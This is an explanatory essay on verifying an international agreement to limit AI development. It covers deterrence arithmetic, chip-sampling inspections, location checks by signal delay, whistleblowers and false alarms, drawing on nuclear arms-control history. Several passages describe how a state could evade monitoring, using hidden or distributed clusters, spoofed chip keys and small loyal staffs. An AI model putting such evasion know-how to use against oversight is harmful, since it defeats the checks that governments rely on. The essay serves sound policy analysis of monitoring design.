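# Starting an international AI agreement with imperfect verification

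## What verification does in an international agreement

Verification is how the parties to an international agreement judge whether the others are keeping it. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons have relied on it for decades. Researchers and officials now ask whether it could also work for an agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as a rule that no country may build very large AI systems without telling the others. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists escalating military conflicts, terrorism, disinformation and large accidents as reasons governments might want such a rule. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, but these have no verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*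 (2026).

Many people think that anything stricter would fail because nobody could check it. McGuire, who was the State Department's lead expert on US–Russia arms control policy in the first Trump administration, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that an AI agreement with Beijing "would be impossible to verify" and that China would probably break it. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington think tank R Street, gives a reason why even trying could be harmful, which is that a limit that is hard to check binds only the party that means to keep it. Five naval powers capped their battleship tonnage in 1922, but Japan left the system in 1934 and built freely, after the others had spent years planning their fleets around the caps. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes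 in history. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that an AI agreement is worthless unless the parties can rule out cheating.

Defenders of verification answer that no arms control agreement has met that standard. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, describes complete verifiability as unachievable and unnecessary. Ola Dahlman, who chaired the scientific expert group for the nuclear test ban negotiations, wrote in UNIDIR's *Arms control verification* (2010) that few verification systems, if any, can detect minor violations. The two sides disagree partly because "verify" can refer to several different tasks.

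### From monitoring to response

Monitoring means gathering information through satellites, sensors, records or inspectors. Verification includes monitoring and two more steps. Analysts turn the information into evidence, and governments or a treaty body then make a compliance judgment, which is a decision about what the evidence shows about a party's conduct. Enforcement is what the other parties do about a violation, from protesting to imposing sanctions.

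*Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes an imagined agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run (the computation that produces an AI model) above a set size, and may carry it out only under monitoring. A joint secretariat receives records of chip use, compares them with chip inventories, and asks for access to a site when the evidence suggests a breach. Suppose one government fills a disused factory with chips left off its inventory and starts a large run there.

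Monitoring may fail because nobody looks in the right place. UNIDIR noted that satellites are poorly suited to finding underground facilities or small activities inside large building complexes. Inspectors at declared sites will not come across an undeclared factory either. Dahlman, writing for UNIDIR, observed that confirming a declared site holds what its owner declared is fairly straightforward, but that it is far harder to establish that no undeclared site exists.

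Suppose a satellite does photograph the factory's new power lines and cooling equipment. The picture becomes evidence only when an analyst studies it. UNIDIR reported in 2003 that even the United States, which had the most advanced equipment of any country, still struggled to use all its data in time. The analyst may also wrongly conclude that the building houses an ordinary commercial data centre.

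Even when the evidence is good, the parties still have to agree on what it means. The accused government may reply that the chips ran several small jobs, each below the limit, or that an operator misread the rules. According to UNIDIR, a compliance process has to establish whether a violation happened, whether it was deliberate, and whether it was a technical lapse or something substantial. It also has to filter out politically motivated allegations. A commission of two rivals may deadlock on every one of these questions, and the accuser must then act alone, if necessary by withdrawing from the agreement.

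Even an agreed finding is useless unless someone acts on it while action can still help. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state demand an inspection of a suspected site, but Dahlman wrote that by 2010 no state had done so, although some had voiced suspicions. For AI, the time available may also shrink. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development during which the supply of computing power keeps growing. As it grows, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In Gan's model, a deal can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter a breakout (a quick escape from the rules to gain an advantage) costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

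### Errors, enforcement and trust

A hidden factory that nobody notices is a missed violation. A false alarm is the opposite error, in which the evidence points to a forbidden run that never took place, perhaps because a new commercial data centre looks much like the factory from above. With a given set of instruments, the parties can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. If the secretariat investigates every building with a large power supply, it will find more hidden factories but also accuse more innocent owners than if it waits for strong proof. Adding a different kind of information, such as chip sales records, can reduce both errors.

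Missed violations and false alarms can both wreck a treaty, though sceptics of AI agreements write mostly about missed violations. A government that wrongly believes the other side has cheated may abandon a deal that both were keeping. UNIDIR warned that even small or unintentional violations may look dangerous between enemies.

A verification system that would miss some violations can still prevent violations, because a government considering one does not know in advance whether its own project would be missed, or for how long. In *AI Verification*, a report on checking military systems such as drones, Mittelsteadt (2021) assumes that a state with enough will and money could deceive inspectors. He concludes that verification is "merely imperfect" rather than fruitless, since a mechanism that leaves a state unsure whether its cheating would be discovered can still reduce harm.

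That uncertainty deters only a government that has something to fear from discovery. As UNIDIR put it, verification can do little to stop a party that does not care about getting caught. The two precedents that R Street cites differ on this point. Japan left the naval treaties openly, so better monitoring would have changed nothing; the other powers lacked a ready response. The Soviet biological programme secretly violated a convention that has no verification system of its own. McGuire's position also depends on enforcement more than the phrase "impossible to verify" suggests. He expects that China would be far more likely to keep an agreement if the United States held a much wider lead in AI, because Beijing "would fear detection and reprisal". His reasoning implies that detection can deter violations when the state that detects them is strong enough to punish them.

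Some tools would make it harder to separate checking a rule from enforcing it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of technical mechanisms for AI agreements, distinguishes between an agreement's rules, the institution that enforces them, and the technical mechanisms. It counts both inspections and export controls as mechanisms, but an inspection only produces information, while an export control keeps chips from a violator even if nobody has detected the violation.

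Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust, as long as each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) calls this "justified confidence", a belief based on evidence rather than the other side's good character. Distrust makes that evidence harder to get. Governments that regard each other as enemies want to see a lot of each other's facilities and show very little of their own, but under the usual rule of reciprocity, each gets only as much access as it grants.

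### Why proposals for AI centre on compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers everything the model will do. Present techniques for studying the inner workings of models are too weak to verify them to other parties, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Proposals for verification therefore tend to focus on what goes into a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs: data (the text, images and other material from which a model learns), algorithms (the methods and code that govern the learning), and computing power, or compute, which carries out the learning.

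Compute comes from chips. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers began to train AI systems on graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed for drawing images, and companies now make chips especially for AI. A data centre houses thousands of these chips, along with their power supply, cooling and network cables. Developers use the chips for training and inference. During training, the chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's numbers until it performs well. During inference, the finished model performs tasks such as answering a question or writing computer code, often in many copies at once. Training is the most compute-intensive part of developing a model, and a large run uses a great many chips together.

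A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. Negotiators can set it as a total number of operations or as a speed in operations per second. Chips that together perform 10¹⁹ operations a second would take about 116 days to reach a total of 10²⁶ operations, and a tenth as many chips would take more than three years. A developer who wants a large model soon must therefore run many chips at once, which makes a large training run conspicuous.

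Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on its physical properties. Large clusters of chips need a lot of power and space. A supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas anyone who holds a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model can copy it and pass it on. Inspectors can count chips and measure computation. Chip production is also highly concentrated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. The Board also reports that the compute used to train the most capable models roughly doubled every six months over a decade.

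Compute is still only a proxy for what governments care about, which is what the models can do. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some specialised models may be dangerous without needing much compute. The example of declared training runs in War on the Rocks shows further gaps, which need different remedies. Hidden clusters have to be found, while the parts of a run split among several firms or countries have to be added up, because each may look small. Better algorithms create a problem that inspectors cannot solve, because they allow a run that obeys the rule to produce a more capable model than the negotiators had in mind. The same cluster may also serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes, so counting its chips does not show what they are being used for.

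Some draft agreements would restrict AI research as well as chips. Research restrictions apply more to what people study and write than to what hardware they own. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with these restrictions.

### The argument in four premises

The case for starting an AI agreement with imperfect verification has four premises:

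1. An agreement needs detection good enough to deter significant violations, meaning those large enough to change the balance between the parties. It does not need certainty.
2. Present tools reach that level for some rules on AI.
3. Operating a limited system can raise confidence and allow stronger rules.
4. Believing verification impossible delays both the tools and the agreement.

The standard for detection comes from arms control practice. Under UNIDIR's test, a verification system must have a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act.

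Opinions about the tools are further apart. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would require major investment in equipment. They expect detailed rules on AI in mobile devices, such as weapons, to be much harder to verify. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers existing commercial technology probably good enough to begin with, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from a great power. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI risk firm Gladstone AI, discusses the harder task of verifying a complete halt to Chinese AI development after a disaster. He told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that today's verification technology would not let the United States be confident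 that China had stopped. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert estimates for verification through the chips themselves ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

Baker uses nuclear history to argue that a limited verification system can grow, since all the strongest nuclear systems followed weaker ones. He recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI, with legal powers that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the will.

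Mittelsteadt wrote in 2021 that discussion of AI arms control had faltered partly because practical ways to verify it were lacking, and Harack and colleagues argue that investing in verification now can shape what is politically possible later. The remaining premise adds that disbelief in verification holds back this investment, so the tools remain missing and their absence seems to confirm the disbelief.

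Any of the four claims could be false even if the others are true. For example, deterrence might not require certainty, but today's tools might still be too weak to deter violations. Or a limited system might work well for years without persuading any government to accept a stricter one.

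## How much detection is enough

The first premise is that an AI agreement needs only enough detection to deter significant violations. The amount depends on what a cheater could gain, what it would lose if caught, and how soon the other parties could react. American officials faced the same question in the 1970s and 1980s, when they had to persuade the Senate to approve missile treaties with the Soviet Union.

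### Certain, adequate or effective

A standard of certainty would require the parties to rule out every violation, however small. *The politics of verification*, written in the 1980s at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that although evidence can prove a government has cheated, no amount of monitoring can prove it hasn't, because something may always have escaped notice.

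Governments also dislike the inspections that would bring them close to certainty. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned all their ground-based intermediate-range nuclear missiles. A week later, Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, admitted in a speech that the treaty could not guarantee that no Soviet missile was hidden. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer even a hope of such a guarantee, and Washington did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right on American soil. The speech is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

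In the 1970s, officials spoke of "adequate" verification instead. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that officials expressed adequacy as a level of confidence, on a five-step scale from high to very low. It referred readers to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's July 1979 testimony on SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range missiles and bombers. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper that two Ohio State University researchers wrote for a mock Senate hearing, gives a fuller definition, under which verification is adequate if it makes timely discovery likely enough to deter a significant violation. The researchers saw no need to detect every small breach, since the aim was to secure the treaty's benefits, not to win legal arguments.

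The Reagan administration preferred the word "effective". Nitze's test in the 1987 speech was whether the United States could detect "any militarily significant noncompliance in time for us to respond appropriately". This wording differs little from the Mershon definition, but SIPRI recorded that the administration considered verification effective only if the evidence left much less ambiguity. The INF Treaty went well beyond satellite monitoring by letting American inspectors count the Soviet missiles, watch their destruction, return to former bases at short notice and monitor the plant that had assembled the main type.

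| Standard | Which violations the parties must detect | How surely | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | All of them | Completely | Before any harm |
| "Adequate" (1970s) | Strategically significant ones | Enough to deter them | In time to react |
| "Effective" (1980s) | Militarily significant ones | With confidence, helped by on-site inspection | In time to respond |

Nitze defended the INF Treaty before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in January 1988. He told the senators that no verification regime could assure them that nothing was hidden. But he said the Soviets could keep a significant secret force "only at great cost and risk, and with steadily decreasing reliability", because they could not test-fly the missiles without giving themselves away (Belcher, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, Washington Times, 1988). William Colby, a former CIA director, made the same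 distinction to the committee a few weeks later. He said the Soviets might hide several weapons, but they could not hide "an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

Both of the weaker standards depend on what counts as significant, and people disagreed about this. Senator Jesse Helms cited intelligence estimates that the Soviets might have up to 300 more missiles than the 650 they had declared, which would have left almost a third of the force undeclared. Nitze replied that the declared figures were broadly within the range of American estimates. *The Verification Issue*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, argued that earlier Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and that verification had not deterred them. Its main example was a new long-range missile, the SS-25. Technical experts can narrow such disputes, but as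 War on the Rocks observes, how much uncertainty to accept is ultimately a political judgment.

What counts as significant may also change over the life of an agreement. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, argued in 1961 that disarmament could begin with little inspection and would need more as arsenals shrank. To use invented numbers, ten hidden missiles matter little when each side keeps 1,000 but a great deal when each keeps 20. By the same reasoning, an agreement that only requires governments to declare large training runs could tolerate more uncertainty than one that stops them. SIPRI doubted that governments behave this way. Arsenals grew after 1961, so by Wiesner's reasoning governments should have demanded less verification, but their demands became stricter.

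### When cheating does not pay

The Mershon definition leaves open how high a chance of discovery is "high enough to deter". A simple model gives an answer. Let *p* be the probability that the other side detects a violation in time, *G* the cheater's gain if it does not, and *L* the cheater's loss if it does. Both *G* and *L* are relative to what the cheater would have had by complying. The expected value of cheating is then

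(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

and cheating does not pay when this is below zero, which means when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the gain is 1 and the loss is 4, the threshold is 1/5, so cheating loses on average whenever the chance of detection is above 20%. A monitoring system that missed three out of four violations would be good enough. If the gain rises to 20 and the loss stays at 4, the threshold is 20/24, or about 83%. These payoffs are illustrative, as are all gains, losses and probabilities below without a named source.

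The threshold depends on the penalty for cheating as well as the gain. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* complained that the Soviets had profited from past violations without significant loss, and that a treaty without penalties would give them no incentive to comply. In the model, if a cheater loses nothing when caught, the threshold is 100%, so no amount of monitoring can make cheating unprofitable. With a gain of 20, raising the loss from 4 to 20 lowers the threshold from 83% to 50%.

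Monitoring can also deter by making concealment expensive. If hiding the violation costs *C*, whether or not anyone discovers it, the threshold becomes (*G* − *C*) / (*G* + *L*). With a gain of 20, a loss of 4 and a hiding cost of 5, it falls from 83% to about 63%. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes this point about checks on exported chips. The checks can be worth having even if some smugglers evade them, as long as they make evasion more expensive. Nitze's defence of the INF Treaty fits the same formula. He argued that a secret missile force would be expensive (a higher *C*), that the Soviets might be caught (*p*), and that missiles nobody could test would be worth less every year (a falling *G*).

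Deterrence depends on how likely a potential cheater thinks detection is. Views differ on whether to tell the other side how good the monitoring is. SIPRI thought some secrecy about monitoring helps deter violations. But Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator on SALT II, suspected that American monitoring was better than the Soviets realised and that they would worry more about cheating if they knew more about it.

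Fear that the other side will cheat also raises the threshold. In a note to his study of nuclear verification, Baker writes that weak monitoring tempts states to defect before the other side does. Suppose a government expects to lose 2 if it complies while its rival cheats, and could avoid that loss by cheating too. Compared with complying, its gain from undetected cheating rises from 1 to 3, and its loss from detection falls from 4 to 2. The threshold rises from 20% to 60%, even though the inspections and penalties are the same.

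### If a lead in AI is decisive

For AI, the gain from cheating could be much larger than 20. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the belief that the winner of an AI race would gain unassailable military dominance and that coming second could mean annihilation. The essay calls the race misguided, but governments that hold this belief would act on it. One argument for the belief is that AI systems may soon be able to design their own successors, so a small lead would keep growing. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to prepare to slow such research through international coordination. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, their letter implies that the companies are close to fully automating AI research.

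If the gain is 1,000 and the loss stays at 4, the chance of detection has to exceed 99.6%. That is close to certainty, the standard that arms control gave up. So someone who accepts everything Nitze said about missiles could still reject an AI agreement with imperfect verification.

One reply is that nobody knows in advance whether a secret training run will produce a decisive lead. The run may fail, or the rival may catch up within months. Suppose cheating has a 10% chance of bringing a gain of 20 and a 90% chance of bringing only 1. The expected gain is then 2.9, and with a loss of 4 the threshold falls to 42%. But the reply becomes weaker as the possible gain grows. If the larger gain is 1,000 instead of 20, the expected gain is about 101 and the threshold is still 96%. Doubts about the outcome will not deter a government that thinks even a small chance of permanent dominance is worth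 almost any risk.

A better reply is that a small violation rarely brings the full gain. A modest hidden run may bring only a modest advantage, while a run large enough to overtake everyone else would be easier to find. For example, a monitoring system might have a 30% chance of detecting a small violation worth 1 to the cheater and a 90% chance of detecting a large one worth 20. If a cheater who is caught loses 4, deterrence requires detection chances above 20% and 83% respectively, so the system deters both. This reply fails if a small violation can bring a large gain, for example through better algorithms.

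The loss from being caught may grow along with the gain from cheating. A rival that thinks second place means annihilation would probably do much more than impose sanctions if it discovered a secret project. If both the gain and the loss were 1,000, the detection threshold would be only 50%. This argument holds only if the rival is able and willing to act and the cheater expects it to.

None of these replies helps if one country expects to win openly. War on the Rocks notes that a leader who expects a durable and decisive advantage has no incentive to accept monitoring. Better detection can stop a country from cheating on a deal it wants, but it doesn't give a country that expects to win a reason to sign.

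### Detection before the gain is secured

In the model, detection counts towards *p* only if it happens before the cheater has secured the gain. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the AI model, they have information but, in the words of War on the Rocks, "not a warning".

Missile treaties could tolerate delays in detection because major weapons programmes were slow. The Mershon researchers estimated that one took at least ten years from research to deployment. In April 1979, after the United States had lost two listening posts in Iran, Brown said the country would need about a year to regain the ability to verify SALT II adequately. He did not regard the gap as decisive. One of his arguments, The New York Times reported, was that the Soviets would need a "period of years" to complete work that might violate the treaty.

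A training run may last only a few months. Suppose monitors have a 20% chance of noticing a secret project each month, independently of the other months. They would have a 93% chance of noticing it over a year, but only 59% over a four-month run. If the other side needs a month to confirm the evidence and respond, only the first three months count, and the chance of noticing it in time is 49%. This is well above the 20% threshold for a small gain, but far below 83%.

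Monitors can gain time by looking for preparations for a run, such as buying or diverting chips, equipping a building and connecting the power. If those preparations take eight months and are as visible as the run itself, the monitors again have about a year. They can also watch from inside for the start of a run. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres could make it extremely difficult to carry out an unapproved run unnoticed. That is plausible for sites that inspectors can enter, but the argument does not apply to sites they do not know about.

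A cheater may still gain from a run that is stopped halfway, since a partly trained model and the lessons from training it can be useful. If the cheater keeps a share *s* of the gain even after detection, the threshold rises to *G* / ((1 − *s*)*G* + *L*). With a gain of 20 and a loss of 4, keeping a tenth of the gain raises the threshold from 83% to 91%. Keeping a fifth raises it to 100%, because the gain the cheater keeps equals the loss from the penalty. The parties would then have to increase the penalty or make the cheater give up what it had gained. The possible consequences suggested in War on the Rocks include stricter inspection and suspended access to markets.

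### Finding missing chips by sampling

Tim Fist, who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, roughly estimates that an AI agreement might need around 10,000 inspections a year to give 90% confidence that all of the world's AI chips are where they are supposed to be. In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, he put the number of chips at about 20 million. He compared his estimate with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which he said carries out about 3,000 inspections a year to check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, also gives a figure of about 3,000 IAEA verification activities a year, at more than 1,300 facilities.

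Fist mentioned a model but did not describe it. Simple random sampling shows what 10,000 checks could achieve. Imagine a register that lists the location of every chip. Inspectors pick entries at random and go to see whether the chip is there. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing, the chance that one check finds nothing wrong is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* checks all find nothing wrong is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip, this has to equal 0.1, which gives

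*n* = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − *f*).

With 10,000 checks, *f* is about 0.023%, or about 4,600 of the 20 million chips. The inspectors would therefore have a 90% chance of discovering a diversion of that size, a higher chance for larger diversions and a lower one for smaller ones. They could not be 90% confident that every chip was in place, because to have a 90% chance of noticing a single missing chip, they would have to check 18 million.

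Whether 4,600 chips are a significant violation depends on the rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use of AI compute as using thousands of chips for several months, and 4,600 chips fall within that range. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second (a round number for illustration), they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eight months and 10²⁷ in nearly seven years. The same sampling programme could be slightly too weak for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but more than sufficient for a threshold of 10²⁷.

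The calculation covers a full year of checks. If a cheater diverts 4,600 chips and finishes with them in four months, inspectors complete only a third of the checks, about 3,300, and the chance of detection drops from 90% to 54%. In the example with a gain of 20 and a loss of 4, that drop is enough to remove the deterrent. The chance of detection within four months would reach 90% only if inspectors worked three times as fast or the cheater diverted three times as many chips, about 13,800.

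It also assumes that inspectors recognise a missing chip every time. If owners could sometimes deceive them, for example by moving another chip into the empty place or copying a serial number, more chips could disappear unnoticed. If checks work only 80% of the time, about 5,800 chips would have to be diverted, rather than 4,600, for inspectors to have a 90% chance of detecting the diversion.

Fist's comparison with the IAEA depends on what he means by an inspection. The calculation above counts each chip examined as one check, whereas the IAEA's activities take place at whole facilities. Inspectors who examined 50 chips per visit could do 10,000 checks in 200 visits. However, chips in the same building are not independent samples. If all the missing chips came from one building, checking 50 chips in another would not detect the loss, so 200 visits might be too few. IAPS considers on-site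 inspections effective but too laborious for routine use, and recommends them for high-risk exports. Focusing on risky owners would find more violations per visit, but some checks would have to stay random, or cheaters would look for owners who seemed safe.

Random checks cover only chips on the register, so they give no information about chips that nobody has declared. In the same interview as Fist, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security said that there is probably already a lot of untracked computing power in the world. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports compulsory location checks on chips, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. If a register of 20 million chips still listed those chips at their original buyers' addresses, about 330 random checks would have a 90% chance of exposing the diversion.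 If the chips had never been registered, even 10,000 checks would find none of them.

Baker found that the IAEA's earlier nuclear inspection system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although all the weapons programmes involved were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. The strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failures and detected every serious violation known to have been attempted under them. This record is encouraging, but there were at most a few such attempts. If there were three, a system with only a 50% chance of detecting each would still have caught them all one time in eight. The record also leaves out any violation that nobody discovered.

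### Combining several checks

Several checks together can be good enough even if none of them is alone. Suppose three independent checks each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation. The chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together they have an 87.5% chance of detecting it. That would be enough to deter even the violation with a gain of 20 and a loss of 4.

The Mershon researchers used this arithmetic in 1979. To field a new missile secretly, the Soviets would have had to hide its development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50% chance of noticing each stage, which they considered too pessimistic, all four would escape detection 6% of the time. An AI project has comparable stages. A government has to obtain the chips, prepare a site and train the model before it can use it. Noticing only the last stage would usually be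 too late, which leaves three useful chances to notice and brings the chance of detection back to 87.5%.

Multiplying the probabilities like this is correct only if the checks fail independently. Often they will not, because the same precaution can defeat several of them. An underground hall with its own generators, stocked with undeclared chips and run by a few loyal engineers, might escape satellites, chip inspectors and whistleblowers. If one cheater in five has a site that escapes all three checks, and each check still detects half of all violations overall, then each must detect 62.5% of the violations at ordinary sites. The combined chance of detection falls from 87.5% to 76%, which is below the 83% threshold. If all three checks always failed together, the second and third would add nothing and the combined chance would be 50%.

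Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for AI, which they call "largely independent". One uses features built into the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence). But some layers share weaknesses. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both work less well if a project has a small staff who are loyal to it or good at lying. Baker and colleagues also expect that cheaters could get around the chip and device layers until researchers make substantial progress. The six layers therefore don't yet provide six separate chances of detection.

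### False alarms

Adding checks increases false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of honest sites, and any one flag raises an alarm, about 14% of those sites will face a false alarm.

Even a single check with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose two of 200 data centres are breaking the rules, and a check detects 80% of violations but wrongly flags 5% of honest sites. On average, it will raise 1.6 correct alarms (80% of 2) and 9.9 false ones (5% of 198), so only about 14% of alarms are real. If nobody is cheating, the same check still produces an average of ten false alarms per round of inspections.

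A party that treated each of these alarms as proof would soon wreck the agreement. It would also weaken deterrence, because a government that might be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. If an honest government faces a probability *q* of suffering the loss *L* because of a false alarm, the detection threshold rises to (*G* + *qL*) / (*G* + *L*). With a gain of 1, a loss of 4 and a 25% risk of wrongful punishment, the threshold rises from 20% to 40%.

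The usual remedy is to run a second, different check before accusing anyone. Suppose inspectors visit each flagged site and have the same error rates as the first check, but make independent mistakes. On average, 1.28 real violations and about 0.5 false alarms would remain after both checks, so 72% of the remaining alarms would be real. However, the chance of catching a given violator would fall from 80% to 64%, which is more than enough if the threshold is 20% but too low if it is 83%.

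An alarm can also lead to a question instead of a penalty. The Mershon researchers argued that the United States could raise a suspicion with the Soviets without proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that the reply would be evidence too. A candid answer would increase confidence in the treaty. If the answer was evasive, the United States could demand that the Soviets correct the problem or threaten to relax its own compliance in the same area. This approach makes a high rate of false alarms less of a problem, as long as questions are easy to ask and both sides have time to answer them.

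Sometimes the evidence fits both compliance and cheating. SIPRI describes a scheme in which a country moves a permitted number of missile launchers among a larger number of shelters and opens some shelters at random so that the other side's satellites can count the launchers inside. Suppose there are 200 shelters and the limit is 20 launchers. The country opens 40 shelters and the satellites detect five launchers. An honest country with 20 launchers and a cheater with 30 would each produce this result about 18% of the time, so observers who trusted the country beforehand and those who did not could both say that the count supported them. Opening 160 shelters would usually show which it was, since an honest country would reveal about 16 launchers and the cheater about 24, but it would also reveal where most of the missiles were.

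## What can be checked about AI development with present tools

The second premise is that present tools can detect enough to support some rules on AI. Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that nobody is using large numbers of chips in secret. A tool that works well for one of these may be useless for the other. A government may want evidence that its rival's chips are where they were registered, that the rival has no large secret data centres, that a given cluster only runs finished models, or that a declared job is the one that actually ran. In most technical designs, an operator runs the data centre, and a verifier acting for the other side looks for evidence of what happens there.

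### Where the declared chips are

Chip accounting starts with a record of where the chips are on a given day. Governments can build this record by monitoring the factories that make the chips, or by declaring their existing stocks and letting inspectors count them. They then need to know whether any chips have moved. Inspectors and security cameras can monitor the data centres, or the chips can report their own location (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*).

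Inspections require access to buildings but no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart thought governments could begin them immediately. They wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects that powerful AI would most likely kill everyone if companies built it under current conditions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an updated account of their work, suggests inspections like those under START, a nuclear arms treaty. Inspectors would count chips, examine them for tampering and audit the site's security. The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would rely on chip tracking to verify its limits on training.

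Checking chips' locations by signal delay would reduce the number of visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored in its hardware, and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The strict limit, using the speed of light in a vacuum, is 1,500 kilometres. With several servers, each measurement gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

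This method can show that a chip is still in roughly the right region, but not that it is in the right building. Scher and Thiergart count that as an advantage, because an operator may not want to reveal an exact address. The main weakness is that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and MIRI notes that manufacturers did not design current chips to resist a well-resourced attacker. For now, the method is better suited to checking commercial buyers than to checking a government that has the chips in its own laboratories. A chip that stops replying may just be broken or switched off, so someone still has to go and look.

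### Whether large undeclared data centres exist

Satellites and other intelligence tools are better at finding buildings than at showing what the computers inside them are doing. Harack and colleagues expect such tools to show the broad outline of a country's investment in chips and power supply, but little about its computations. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers of verification.

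Large data centres are much easier to find by satellite than small ones. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, a site with 100,000 chips needs 150 megawatts. Its power lines and cooling plant would be hard to hide. The 4,600 missing chips in the earlier sampling example would need only about 7 megawatts, an ordinary load for a large factory.

A secret project may not need a single large site either. In ordinary training, the chips have to exchange data constantly, so developers keep them close together. Newer methods divide the work among separate groups of chips that exchange results only occasionally. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. They therefore recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Harack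 and colleagues assume that training across many sites will lose almost no efficiency, so verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

Inspectors can use supply-chain records to estimate how many chips are unaccounted for, by subtracting the number registered at declared sites from the number manufacturers report making. But the difference also includes broken chips, chips in transit and clerical errors. If the world has 20 million AI chips, as Tim Fist estimates, an error of 1% amounts to 200,000 chips, more than 40 times the 4,600 in the sampling example. The records could be much more accurate for chips made after an agreement begins, because inspectors could follow each one from the factory by its serial number. Chips that firms sold or smuggled before then would be harder to account for.

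Staff on a secret project can report it even if satellites don't detect it. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to implement, with precedents in other fields. How much they help depends on the size and loyalty of the staff. If each member of staff independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87% with 200 staff and 18% with 20. The chance is also 18% with 200 staff if the government has chosen them so carefully that each has only a 0.1% chance of reporting.

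Interviews with staff can expose inconsistent stories, and intelligence agencies can recruit sources and intercept messages without the other side's permission. However, other countries may find it hard to check an agency's claims, especially if it will not reveal its source.

In late 2026, governments could probably find a very large new data centre by combining these methods. The chance of finding a few thousand chips spread among ordinary buildings depends mostly on informants and old sales records, both of which are hard to quantify.

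### Whether a cluster is training or only running models

An agreement might allow a cluster to run finished models (inference) but forbid large training runs there. The clearest difference between these two uses is how much data the chips exchange, and counting the chips cannot show which use is taking place. During ordinary training, the chips repeatedly calculate small corrections to the model's numbers and must combine them before continuing. During inference, a small group of chips can answer a question without exchanging data with the others, and only text goes in and out.

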